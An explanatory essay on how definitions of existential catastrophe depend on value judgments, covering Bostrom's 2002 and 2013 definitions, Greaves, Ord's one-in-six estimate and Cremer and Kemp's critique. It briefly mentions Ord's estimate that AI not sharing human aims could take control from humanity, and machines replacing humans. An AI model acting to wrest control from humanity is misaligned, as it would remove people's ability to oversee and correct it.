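# Value-laden wording in definitions of existential catastrophe

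## What a definition of existential catastrophe has to settle

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity, or that damages its future so badly and lastingly that the loss is comparable to humanity's end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into use in this sense in a 2002 paper, and a small academic field has since grown up around it. Its members study nuclear war, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence, extreme climate change and asteroid impacts, and try to estimate how likely each is to cause such a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2024) report in *Democratising Risk* that the field's institutions have received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists and that its ideas have reached reports by the UN Secretary-General.

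Most of the difficulty comes from the words "damages its future so badly". Extinction is a matter of fact, but deciding whether a future in which people survive is bad enough to belong in the same class requires a view of what makes a future good. People disagree about that, sometimes deeply. Writers on the subject have taken sides, deliberately left the question open, or tried to define existential catastrophe in a way that avoids it.

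### Risk, catastrophe and extinction

An existential catastrophe is a type of possible event, and an existential risk is the risk of that event. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) treats this much as clear in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, but in practice people mix the two up. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives an example from a biosecurity paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that each global pandemic arising from a certain kind of research had a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Readers have to work out that this means one such pandemic in ten thousand would kill everybody, not that one in ten thousand would carry some danger of doing so, since any global pandemic carries at least a little of that danger.

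Extinction is the obvious case of an existential catastrophe, but a definition may also need to cover disasters that humanity survives. Suppose a government takes control of the whole world, with surveillance and weapons so good that nobody can ever remove it. The takeover might kill fewer people than many wars have, and the population might even grow afterwards. But nearly everyone born from then on lives a poor and frightened life. Because of this harm to every later generation, the takeover may be as bad as extinction, and some people would call it worse.

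A definition that covers only extinction leaves this case out, so Greaves and most others in the field want a wider one. In her other cases, a nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilization never returning, or climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction come any sooner. Analysts who worry about extinction have reason to worry about outcomes like these too, because the technologies that could kill everyone could also cause them.

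"Existential" is arguably an odd word for a dictatorship whose subjects all continue to exist. Greaves has some sympathy with this complaint, but she takes it as a reason to look for a better word, since the wider concept would need a definition under any name. One could also reply that a flourishing future fails to exist under such a dictatorship.

Even global catastrophes, the wider class, must be disasters of worldwide scale. Humanity may recover from them, and most conceivable ones are not existential. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, wrote *The Precipice* (2020), which introduced many readers outside the field to the idea of existential risk. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he puts Covid's death toll at more than 25 million but says the pandemic was not an existential risk.

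### Facts and judgments of value

A coroner can establish that a patient died without holding any view about what makes a life go well. Judging whether the treatment harmed the patient can require such a view. If she was in great pain and had weeks to live, two people who agree on every medical fact may still disagree about whether a treatment that hastened her death harmed her.

Definitions of existential catastrophe can be descriptive or evaluative. People can apply a descriptive definition, such as "every human being has died", from the facts alone. Greaves calls a definition "purely descriptive" if it uses no evaluative concepts. Applying an evaluative definition, such as "an event about as bad as extinction", requires judging what is good or bad. Even a descriptive definition can be hard to check. Whether a world dictatorship will last forever is a question of fact, but nobody could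 know the answer a year after the takeover.

Disagreement about values remains under a descriptive definition, but it shifts to a different question. Two people with different values who share a descriptive definition will agree on which events are existential catastrophes and disagree on how bad those events are. If they share an evaluative definition, they will agree that every existential catastrophe is terrible and disagree on which events qualify. Greaves sees no clear advantage in either kind of definition, but Cremer and Kemp do. They object that defining existential risk by a loss of value ties the whole field to one group's values.

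Judging whether the dictatorship is as bad as extinction requires an axiology, which is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. What anyone ought to do about those outcomes is a separate question.

The axiology that comes up most often here is the total view, or totalism, on which an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. A happy life that never begins therefore counts as a loss. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, and trillions more could follow, according to the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the assistant minister and economist Andrew Leigh. If so, on the total view, nearly all of the loss from extinction would be lives that never begin.

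Rival theories, known as person-affecting views, hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Leigh explains them using a contrast he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, between making people happy and making happy people. Many of these views give no weight to making happy people. On a strict version, extinction is terrible for those it kills, but the people who would have come later lose nothing because they never exist.

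The benchmark "as bad as extinction" limits a definition to enormous disasters only if extinction itself is enormously bad. Extinction may not be that bad on a person-affecting view, or on a view that puts preventing suffering far ahead of adding happiness. Greaves assumes for her purposes that extinction would be enormously bad, and says that anyone who rejects this assumption will need another benchmark. She expects such people to still want the wider concept of existential catastrophe, since many of them would count a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe of the relevant size.

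The last concept needed here is expected value, the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. If humanity has a 90% chance of a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of a future worth nothing, the expected value is 90. An event that reverses those odds lowers it to 10, even though the good future may still come about.

### Five choices

Anyone who defines existential catastrophe has to decide who counts as humanity. If *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into a different species, the human species would be extinct, but that need not be a bad outcome. Greaves therefore reads "humanity" as short for Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, which includes evolved or engineered descendants, and perhaps machines, but excludes unrelated aliens. Convergence Analysis does not count it as extinction if humanity gives way to a descendant that "we'd be happy to be replaced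 by". This condition makes even the seemingly most factual part of the definition depend on a value judgment, because somebody has to decide which successors are good enough.

A definition also has to settle which kind of loss counts, whether deaths, welfare, or the chance of something better later on. Bostrom's best-known wording refers to the potential for "desirable" development and Ord's to humanity's long-term potential, while Greaves prefers to use expected value. The world dictatorship causes few deaths but a very large loss of welfare, so whether it qualifies can depend on this choice alone.

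A definition has to specify how large the loss must be. Ord says that in an existential catastrophe the greater part of humanity's potential is gone and very little remains, and he deliberately leaves the threshold vague. Greaves suggests that a cut-off of either 50 or 90 percent of the value at stake would be reasonable. An event that destroys two thirds of that value is an existential catastrophe under the 50 percent cut-off but not under the 90 percent one, and no further fact about the event will settle which cut-off is right.

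Permanence also comes in degrees. Suppose the dictatorship falls after three hundred years and civilization recovers completely. Those centuries would hold more misery than any war in history, but they would not be an existential catastrophe under a definition that requires a permanent loss. Bostrom and Ord require permanence, and so does Greaves's preferred definition.

A definition has to say what a loss is measured against, which is the choice readers most easily miss. If humanity stayed forever at today's level of wealth, knowledge and justice, nobody would have lost anything compared with the present, but the loss could be vast compared with what people might have achieved. Ord counts such a permanent freeze as an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its current state. Greaves needs a comparison because she speaks of losing a large *fraction* of the future's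 value, so she has to say what a total loss would be. She takes it to be the amount lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

### One in six

Readers who lose track of the definition can misunderstand the best-known number in the field. In *The Precipice*, a table of Ord's personal estimates puts the total chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. His definition includes extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that one row of the table, at 1 in 50, covers a mix of human-made dangers that includes dystopian scenarios. Ord offers all the figures as rough orders of magnitude. In 2024 he revisited his estimates for climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and said that none had changed much.

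The figure's meaning began to shift almost immediately. Ord discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast in the week his book came out (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *#72*). Robert Wiblin introduced the table as a list of chances of human extinction. Ord replied that one in six was his best guess at how likely humanity is to lose its potential this century, whether through extinction, irrevocable collapse or something similar.

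Later in the same interview, he broke down the largest entry, the one in ten for artificial intelligence that does not share human aims. He sees about a 50 percent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, about a 20 percent chance that humanity does not stay in charge of its own future through the transition, which gives 10 percent overall. He is estimating the chance of a loss of control, which might or might not mean that everyone dies.

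Journalists, a minister and at least one scholar have nonetheless reported the numbers as chances of extinction. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, a 2023 article in The Conversation, quotes Ord's term correctly in its opening lines but then calls his table one of "potential extinction events". Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 journal review, *Extinction of the human species*, correctly gives the total as a chance of existential catastrophe, but a few lines later reports the one in ten for AI as a likelihood of extinction. He had warned readers that he would use the terms interchangeably.

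Leigh gave no such warning. In his lecture he defines extinction as the complete loss of the species, with "no survivors, no recovery, no second act", then gives Ord's one in six as the odds of "such a catastrophe". De Silva, in *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*, reported both sentences for the Australian news agency AAP. In an earlier article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Leigh called the figure the chance of a "species-ending event" and extended it over ten centuries. If humanity gets through each century with probability 5/6, it gets through ten in a row with probability (5/6)¹⁰, or about 0.16, so he concluded that there is roughly a five in six chance that humans never reach the year 3000. The arithmetic is correct if the risk stays constant. But Ord's number does not support the conclusion, because it also covers outcomes such as permanent dictatorship,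 under which humans would still exist in the year 3000, possibly in their billions.

Ord's estimate of one in six covers all existential catastrophes, including extinction, collapse and dystopia. On that estimate, the chance of extinction is at most one in six. It must be lower if collapse or dystopia has any real probability, but we can't work out how much lower from the total alone.

The gap has consequences for the sums that economists do. Leigh sets out the value of the future as

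W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt,

where u(c_t) is the utility people get from consumption at time t, ρ is the rate at which the formula discounts later utility, and S_t is a survival term that equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 once it is extinct. Under the dictatorship S_t stays at 1 forever, and the damage has to show up in u, as lives that go badly. Leigh does allow that a disaster which rules out recovery might belong with extinction, but his survival term has no place for one that leaves people alive. Someone who feeds one in six into S_t will overstate the chance that humanity dies out and leave the dictatorship out of the calculation altogether.

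Reading the whole one-in-six risk as a risk of extinction could affect a real decision. A world authority with total surveillance might make it less likely that anyone releases a pathogen capable of killing everybody, but more likely that a government nobody can remove takes hold. A minister who reads the figure this way has a strong argument for the surveillance and no estimate of how much it might raise the risk of such a government.

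## Bostrom's definition: losing the potential for desirable development

Nick Bostrom has published two versions of the definition of existential risk that most later writers quote, revise or attack. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) applies the term to a risk that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) applies it to a risk that "Earth-originating intelligent life" will face "premature extinction", or that its "potential for desirable future development" will suffer "permanent and drastic destruction".

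Bostrom's 2002 account already relied on a value judgment, although the word "desirable" appeared in his explanation rather than in the definition itself. He explained that a disaster is "terminal" for people if it kills them, or if it does them such lasting damage that they have little chance of "the sort of life they aspire to". One of his four kinds of existential disaster was a future that achieves only a narrow band of what is "possible and desirable", and he admitted that nobody can tell which futures belong in this category without knowing what is desirable.

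What counts as an existential disaster can depend heavily on which futures count as desirable. If a desirable future has to include a large share of the people alive today, then even a smooth transition to a highly advanced civilization eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because almost everyone now living would die before it arrived. The 150,000 deaths that occurred each day when Bostrom wrote would be part of a disaster already under way. Bostrom raised this possibility but did not resolve it.

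Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, called the 2002 definition "thoroughly normative", arguing that no fact can settle what "potential" means. A transhumanist may think that humanity fulfills its potential by using technology to move beyond present human limits, while an anarcho-primitivist may think that it does so by going back to hunting and gathering. The 2013 wording does not settle that disagreement, but it lets readers see from the definition itself that people can disagree.

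### The 2013 wording, phrase by phrase

The word "premature" is also new. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and an end that nobody could have postponed is not a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. In the 2013 paper, extinction is premature if it comes before humanity reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest level of technology it could ever attain. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research center that Bostrom founded, instead counts extinction as a catastrophe if it comes before the heat death of the universe or before humanity has fully realized its "potential for creating value". Judging whether an extinction is premature under the second condition requires a view about how much value was still to come.

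Bostrom uses "Earth-originating intelligent life" to mean humanity and whatever it turns into. He sees no reason to suppose that the boundaries of a biological species coincide with what people have reason to value. But the phrase would also cover another intelligent species that evolved on Earth millions of years after people died out. MichaelA (2020) therefore prefers to speak of humanity or its "descendants" in *Existential risks are not just about humanity*.

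Torres describes a worse case, in which someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a computer, where it copies itself, becomes vastly more intelligent than any human and kills every human. The copies then settle the cosmos and live happily. Read literally, the definition does not count this as an existential catastrophe, because Earth-originating intelligent life has neither died out nor lost its potential. A defender could answer that a future built on the murder of humanity is not "desirable". Many people would accept that answer, but a strict totalist might not if the killers were numerous and happy enough.

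"Permanent" excludes anything humanity recovers from. Bostrom's 2002 example is a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade, which he calls extremely horrible but endurable. Torres objects that the word also excludes a civilization that is crippled for a billion years and then recovers. Bostrom doesn't quantify "drastic" in either version. He comes closest in his account of badly flawed futures, where people achieve only a small part of the value they could have achieved.

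The last phrase, "potential for desirable future development", shifts the focus from how people are living to what they could still achieve. The Future of Humanity Institute compares the loss to a life sentence in prison or severe brain damage. A prisoner may be healthy and well fed but still lose most of the life she could have had. Similarly, a comfortable world can count as a catastrophe if it has lost the chance of something far better, while a wretched one may not if its people can still recover.

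### Technological maturity and the four classes

Bostrom measures that lost chance against technological maturity, which he defines as having capabilities that allow economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilization could presumably settle other star systems using self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and run minds on computers. In the 2013 paper, he sorts existential catastrophes by whether humanity reaches maturity and what happens if it does.

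| Class | Does humanity reach technological maturity? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | Humanity dies out first |
| Permanent stagnation | No | Humanity survives but never gets there |
| Flawed realization | Yes | Humanity gets there in a dismally and irremediably flawed way |
| Subsequent ruination | Yes | Humanity gets there with good prospects, then loses them for good |

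Stagnation can be a collapse with no recovery, an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, or a plateau, where progress levels off somewhere above today's level but far below the maximum. A flawed realization may be flawed from the start, or it may begin well but be bound to decay. Bostrom includes subsequent ruination mainly for completeness. He thinks people alive now can do nothing about it except help humanity reach maturity in good condition.

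These classes roughly match the "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers" of Bostrom's 2002 paper, but there he asked whether humanity became "posthuman", meaning a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and much greater mental and physical capacities. A civilization that mastered nature but chose to leave human bodies and brains alone would have failed that test but could pass the 2013 one, because technological maturity concerns what a civilization is able to do.

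A permanent world dictatorship can belong to either of two classes, depending on its technology. If the rulers freeze technical progress, it counts as permanent stagnation. If they rule a technologically mature civilization but allow only a small part of the good it could contain, it counts as flawed realization. Bostrom listed both versions in 2002. A kind and popular world government that froze technology forever would also count as permanent stagnation, because that class doesn't depend on how cruel the regime is.

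In Bostrom's clearest example of a flawed realization, machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence, but its builders have made the machines in a way that leaves them without conscious experience. The machines build, calculate and trade, and their civilization may be enormously rich. Yet arguably none of this is good for anyone, because no one there feels pleasure, pain or satisfaction.

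The case shows why Bostrom needs the word "desirable". The machines are intelligent and come from Earth, so intelligent life in his sense has not died out. Their economy and their control over nature may be as great as physics allows, so their potential has not been curtailed if potential just means capability. The outcome is a catastrophe only given a judgment about what makes a future worth having. Whether the machines are conscious is a very hard question of fact, but even if they are not, it takes a value judgment to call their world worthless. Someone who thinks that knowledge or intricate order is good even when nobody experiences it might give the machine civilization some credit. Greaves would also count the takeover as a catastrophe, but as a case of extinction, because she reads "humanity" as life that is sentient as well as intelligent.

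### Is the yardstick neutral?

Bostrom acknowledges some of the value judgments in his definition. He writes in 2013 that the criteria for human extinction and permanent stagnation are "purely descriptive", while those for flawed realization and subsequent ruination are normative, which makes existential risk "in part an evaluative notion". He compares it to "democracy". Anyone can see, without holding any political views, that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, but in other cases people may have to take a stand on a normative question to say whether the word applies.

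He is right about how to apply the criteria. A historian with enough information could establish whether humanity ever came close to the feasible maximum of productivity and control over nature without judging whether that was good.

Using these criteria to identify catastrophes involves a value judgment, even if people can agree on whether they are met. A school might count every pupil who does not go on to university as a failure. People with different views would get the same count from the enrollment records, but the rule still reflects a judgment about what education is for. A pupil who becomes a contented carpenter has good reason to object to that judgment.

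The Future of Humanity Institute states in its FAQ that never developing advanced technology would be an existential catastrophe, because without it humanity could not fully realize its potential for "creating and instantiating value". This judgment combines a claim about value with a claim about what technology can do. Greaves describes the general procedure, in which one starts from an evaluative definition and replaces its evaluative language with descriptive language that one believes picks out the important cases. The replacement depends on one's own values and view of the facts, so somebody with different ones may think the new definition is very different from the original.

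Permanent stagnation fits her account well. The 2013 definition requires the loss of potential for *desirable* development, whereas the criterion for stagnation requires only that technology stops short of the maximum. Stopping short entails that loss only if the missing technology would have made a drastically better future possible. Bostrom argues that it would, but the level of technology alone can't refute someone who disagrees. Critics have based an objection on the case of a just and sustainable world that does without further technology.

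Even Bostrom's 2002 treatment of extinction was not purely descriptive. He considered the view, which he traces to Greek myth and to Schopenhauer, that it would be better not to exist. He wrote that if this view were true, humanity's choosing to die out should not count as an existential disaster, and he called the opposite view an implicit assumption in his definition of a bang. Under the 2013 criterion, humanity's choosing to die out is human extinction whether or not it is better to be alive.

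The judgment matters because people draw practical conclusions from the classification. In 2002 Bostrom argued that we should not blame technology for creating the largest existential risks, since a failure to develop technological civilization would itself be an existential disaster, "because of the way we have defined existential risks". He reasoned that there would be no chance of avoiding such a disaster without technology, and at least some chance with it. The argument is valid but depends entirely on the definition, so it will not persuade someone who doubts that a world with modest technology is a disaster. The FAQ's answer on whether to stop technological progress uses the same argument, along with four others that don't depend on the definition, including that some technologies reduce the risks created by others.

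Bostrom's standard allows for delay, however. Only a *permanent* failure to reach maturity counts as stagnation, so humanity could pause for a century, or for ten thousand years, and still avoid existential catastrophe. By his own calculations, a very long delay is worthwhile if it makes success even slightly more likely.

### From future lives to maxipok

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, set out those calculations for utilitarians, who hold that people should bring about as much welfare as possible. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. He assumes that an advanced civilization could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each of them, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. Dividing one by the other gives

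10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds running at once, or about 10³⁸ human lives for every century of use. Without any simulated minds, and with ten billion biological people around each star, a delay of one second still costs more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concludes from this that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a standard utilitarian, although the argument may at first seem to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use its resources for a billion years, arriving ten million years late would lose one percent of the total, the same expected loss as from one additional percentage point of existential risk. People today could plausibly change the date of arrival by decades at most, but they might well change the probability of arriving at all.

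This argument assumes that future lives are worth living and that a life does not count for less because it comes later. It also assumes that the value of lives adds up, so that a happy person counts for no less because trillions of others are happy too. Bostrom says these assumptions can be loosened somewhat. For example, if part of what is good about the future is diversity, and additional people contribute less and less to it, the conclusion still follows as long as some other significant part of the good keeps adding up. He explicitly makes utilitarian and simplifying assumptions again in 2013.

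The figures now quoted most often come from the 2013 paper, and the FAQ repeats them. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, it has room for 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Biological humans spread across the accessible universe could have at least 10³⁴ years of life. If most future minds run on computers, the lower bound is 10⁵⁴ subjective life-years (years as the simulated people would experience them), or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. The Alignment Forum's entry mistakenly gives 10⁵⁴ as the number of lives.

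With numbers this large, tiny changes in probability matter a great deal. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, saves 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, or a hundred million. The Future of Humanity Institute gives ten times a billion, which is a hundred times too high. Its next calculation is too low. It gives the figure of 10⁵² lives only a 1% chance of being right and supposes that risk falls by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. That comes to 10³⁰ lives, but the Institute gives a hundred billion times a billion, or 10²⁰. Neither error affects the argument, since either result is far larger than the benefit of any ordinary good deed.

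Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² lives also depends on whether the machines' processes are conscious, since that future, like the machine civilization, contains vast computers running intelligent processes. If the processes are conscious and their lives go well, his figures describe the greatest good that humanity could achieve. If none of them are conscious, the same hardware may hold no lives, and he would class the result as an existential catastrophe.

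Additive value also explains why a plateau looks so bad to Bostrom. Suppose that technology levels off for good, and a billion people live well on Earth for the next billion years. That would amount to 10¹⁶ good lives, about a hundred thousand times as many as have been lived so far. Under Bostrom's classification, this is permanent stagnation. Compared with 10⁵² lives, it is almost nothing, one part in 10³⁶. But if additional lives add less and less value, those billion years might already contain most of what is worth having, in which case the loss would not be "drastic". The assumption that value adds up therefore affects both how bad a catastrophe is and what counts as one.

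Bostrom's practical rule is maxipok, short for maximizing the probability of an "okay outcome", which he defines as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He proposed it in 2002, before he published the calculations, and kept it in 2013. He contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Since nobody can rule out extinction, the worst case is always that everyone dies soon, and maximin would therefore imply that we should all live for immediate enjoyment.

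An "okay" outcome in this sense can include wars, famines and pandemics if humanity recovers from them, but not a permanent plateau, however pleasant. Any value judgments in the definition of existential catastrophe are therefore also part of maxipok. Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb for acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, and says that there are other moral aims. *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, 2026) argues against using it even in that role.

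### Reasons that do not depend on utilitarianism

Bostrom's 2013 paper also collects several reasons to prevent existential catastrophes that don't depend on the arithmetic. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks of humanity's future as a vast project, or a network of overlapping projects, that human beings share. It includes the hope for a more just and peaceful society, the search for knowledge, the arts, and people's interest in the lives of their children and grandchildren. Adams thinks we owe this project some loyalty. He cares how history continues, much as a person cares about the shape of her whole life and not just the sum of its pleasant moments.

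Bostrom adds that people have a duty to their ancestors to pass on the civilization they inherited, which earlier generations worked on for thousands of years. He also points out that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences. And he expects that most of the world's people would come to favor reducing existential risk once they had thought about it, even if future generations had no votes. This would be a reason to reduce the risk if public policy should follow from informed democratic deliberation.

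These are good reasons to prevent extinction, and mostly good reasons to prevent a collapse without recovery, but they support the rest of the definition much less evenly. People in a world on a permanent plateau could still raise children, make art and honor their ancestors. Their search for knowledge would presumably run into limits, so Adams might have some complaint, but a far smaller one than Bostrom's. Few people have strong preferences about settling other galaxies. After deliberating, voters might decide to do without technological maturity, and Cremer and Kemp argue that the techno-utopian approach they attribute to the field does not represent what people more widely want.

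Bostrom's argument from moral uncertainty fits technological maturity better. He argues that our present understanding of value may be badly confused, and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. We should therefore keep our options open and try to give humanity better judgment, more ability to cooperate and greater technological power. More technology gives later generations more futures to choose from, whatever they come to value. Someone who is unsure whether a plateau would be good or bad has a reason to avoid getting stuck on one, because people who can go further can also decide to stay where they are.

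He illustrates the danger of choosing too early with a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, an existential risk would remain, because the future they chose might seem best at the time but turn out to be dismally flawed.

This argument requires less agreement about value than the utilitarian one, but still requires some. Bostrom adds the condition that our values must not become corrupted on the way, and telling corruption from improvement takes a value judgment. More technology also does not always mean more options. A weapon that anyone can build, or a surveillance system that nobody can escape, may close off far more futures than it opens. Bostrom acknowledges this, saying that the shortest path to maturity may not be the best one, and that a civilization may be doomed if it acquires certain powers before it has enough insight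 and coordination.

Despite these reasons for thinking existential catastrophes terrible, Bostrom says they are not bad by definition. He writes that their badness is "on no account a conceptual truth", because one existential catastrophe might prevent a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. MichaelA reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. If intelligent beings exist elsewhere, or evolve on Earth after us, they might do a great deal of good with the resources humanity would have used. The loss of humanity's potential might then not be overwhelmingly bad, or might in theory not be bad at all.

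Bostrom's classes of existential catastrophe differ in how far their definitions imply that the outcome is bad. Someone can accept that a plateau is permanent stagnation in Bostrom's sense and still think it is the best future available. No one can consistently think this of a flawed realization, because the term implies that most of the achievable value has been lost. A flawed realization could at most be the lesser evil, for example if a civilization of unconscious machines replaced one in which trillions of conscious beings suffered without end.

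## The objection that Bostrom's definition assumes a techno-utopian future

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp base much of their objection to Bostrom's definition on the fact that it classes a permanent plateau as an existential catastrophe. Of the outcomes he classes this way, a plateau is the one people might most plausibly enjoy living in. Cremer and Kemp first set out the objection in a 2021 preprint, when Cremer worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Their 2024 chapter repeats the argument about the plateau almost word for word.

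"Democratising Risk" (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that the field's most influential work belongs to a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond present human limits, such as with much longer lives or more powerful minds. Total utilitarianism holds that people should make the sum of welfare as large as possible. Strong longtermism holds that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very distant future. Someone who holds all three will think that advanced technology could produce an enormous number of wonderful posthuman lives, that missing out on them would be an existential catastrophe, and that people today have an overwhelming duty to prevent this.

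Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold this combination of beliefs. Yet the researchers who use the definition speak about the fate of all humanity, and some of them advise governments. A small group's idea of a good future therefore influences which dangers the rest of the world hears about. Cremer and Kemp call this undemocratic, and they think it is risky because the group may be wrong.

People use this objection to make three complaints about the definition: that its values are wrong, that few people share them, and that the definition doesn't state them openly. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because a survey can show that a value is unpopular but not that it is mistaken, and an author can state a mistaken value openly.

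Bostrom's definition also doesn't need all three beliefs. Strong longtermism concerns what people ought to do, and someone can classify an event without accepting a duty. It becomes relevant with Bostrom's maxipok rule. Transhumanism mattered more in 2002, when his classes depended on whether humanity became posthuman, than in 2013, when he asked only about technological capabilities. But it did not disappear, as Cremer and Kemp quote him as writing in 2013 that "the permanent foreclosure of any possibility" of transforming human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe. He objects there to losing an option, which someone can regret without wanting to use it.

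### A billion good years

Suppose humans live on Earth for the next billion years, sustainably and equitably, without major new technology. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's definition puts this future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They expect many people to find it strange to treat the two as morally equivalent.

The critics are right that this scenario counts as permanent stagnation under Bostrom's definition, because humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. It also ends in human extinction, his other class of catastrophe that occurs before maturity. When the Sun eventually makes Earth uninhabitable, people with no means of leaving will die out, and their extinction will be premature by the 2013 criterion.

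But Bostrom's definition sets a minimum for what counts as an existential catastrophe and doesn't rank the events that meet it. It does not by itself imply that the sustainable world is as bad as nuclear extinction, just as classifying both murder and shoplifting as crimes does not imply that they are equally bad.

On his numbers, the two outcomes are much closer. They are almost equal in how many of the 10⁵² possible lives humanity misses, though one contains 10¹⁶ more good lives than the other. Anyone who finds the comparison absurd is presumably thinking about those additional lives.

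Maxipok gives no weight even to that difference, because neither future is an "okay outcome". Suppose that without a treaty restricting dangerous research, the chance of extinction is 10 percent, the chance of a permanent but pleasant plateau is 10 percent, and the chance of an okay outcome is 80 percent. With the treaty, those chances are 5, 16 and 79 percent. Under maxipok, we should reject the treaty, although it would halve the chance that everyone dies. Bostrom offers maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so he could make an exception here. But his utilitarian arithmetic gives no reason for one, since one percentage point of 10⁵² lives is vastly more than all the lives in the plateau.

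Cremer and Kemp's case is good, but they overstate what Bostrom requires. They write that, on his typology, anything less than "the full exploitation of available matter" is a failure, and that a failure to spread beyond Earth is an existential risk. But Bostrom defines technological maturity by capabilities, so a civilization that learned how to settle the galaxy but chose to stay on Earth could still be mature. A mature civilization can also be imperfect without being a flawed realization.

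This reply doesn't apply to the billion-year world, because its people never acquire the capabilities. It might keep a similar world, whose people acquire the capabilities but don't use them, from counting as an existential catastrophe, but only if each additional life matters less than the one before. If every happy life counts in full, Bostrom would have to call that world a flawed realization. Acquiring capabilities can also be dangerous in itself, so people who don't want anyone to build self-replicating machines would still object even if nobody had to switch them on.

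It may also matter whether the people of the sustainable world could change their minds. Suppose each generation is free to develop new technology and votes against it. The 2013 definition refers to the "destruction" of potential, and these voters have destroyed nothing, since their grandchildren could decide differently. Their world still meets the criterion for permanent stagnation, because that criterion depends only on whether humanity ever reaches maturity. A defender of Bostrom could follow the definition instead of the criterion. A contented society could then be an existential catastrophe only if it had made further progress impossible.

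Even a pleasant technological plateau has drawbacks unrelated to posthumans. The philosopher Émile Torres, who criticized the definition in 2015, has since called for humanity "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that for most of history only half of all children lived to the age of 15, whereas 96 percent do today. Inventors have yet to design a clean cookstove that most people in poor countries want to use, so smoke from traditional stoves still pollutes their homes.

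Some of Brennan's examples, such as premature babies who depend on intensive care, count against giving up existing technology, but Cremer and Kemp's world need not give it up. Still, if technology stayed at today's level for a billion years, people would keep dying of diseases that humanity could have learned to cure. Someone with quite ordinary values can consider this a terrible loss, but considering it comparable to extinction requires values much closer to Bostrom's.

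### Where the values came from

The field's history helps explain why Bostrom's list includes stagnation. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) divides that history into three waves. Scientists had been warning about human extinction for decades before the first wave. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others wrote that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race, and in the 1980s Carl Sagan publicized the danger of nuclear winter. These warnings were mostly about mass death and the collapse of civilization.

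Beard and Torres date the unified field from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which shifted the focus to humanity's failure to fulfill its potential. They trace this shift to two commitments, utilitarianism and transhumanism. Bostrom's abstract does say that we need to understand the transition to a "posthuman" society. A second wave grew with the effective altruism movement after 2009 and emphasized the value of the long-term future. The third draws on fields such as disaster studies and environmental science, and focuses less on ethics. Beard and Torres caution that the waves are not cohesive schools and many scholars have moved between them.

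Transhumanists in the first wave hoped that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and machine intelligence would transform human life, but the same technologies might kill everyone. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued in 2000 that people should stop developing the most dangerous ones. For a transhumanist, this would mean giving up the goal to avoid the danger. A concept that covered only extinction would have made Joy's proposal look very attractive. Bostrom's concept also counts permanently forgoing these technologies as a disaster, so it gives people a reason to develop them safely.

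This history helps explain why someone would want such a concept, but it can't show that the concept is bad. People can have self-interested or eccentric reasons for noticing something true. Parts of the outlook also have other origins. Sagan, from the earlier tradition of concerned scientists, calculated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years. The word is also used much more widely now than it was in 2002. Burning Shore's *Existential* (2026) illustrates this with a newspaper column about cosmetic surgery in Hollywood.

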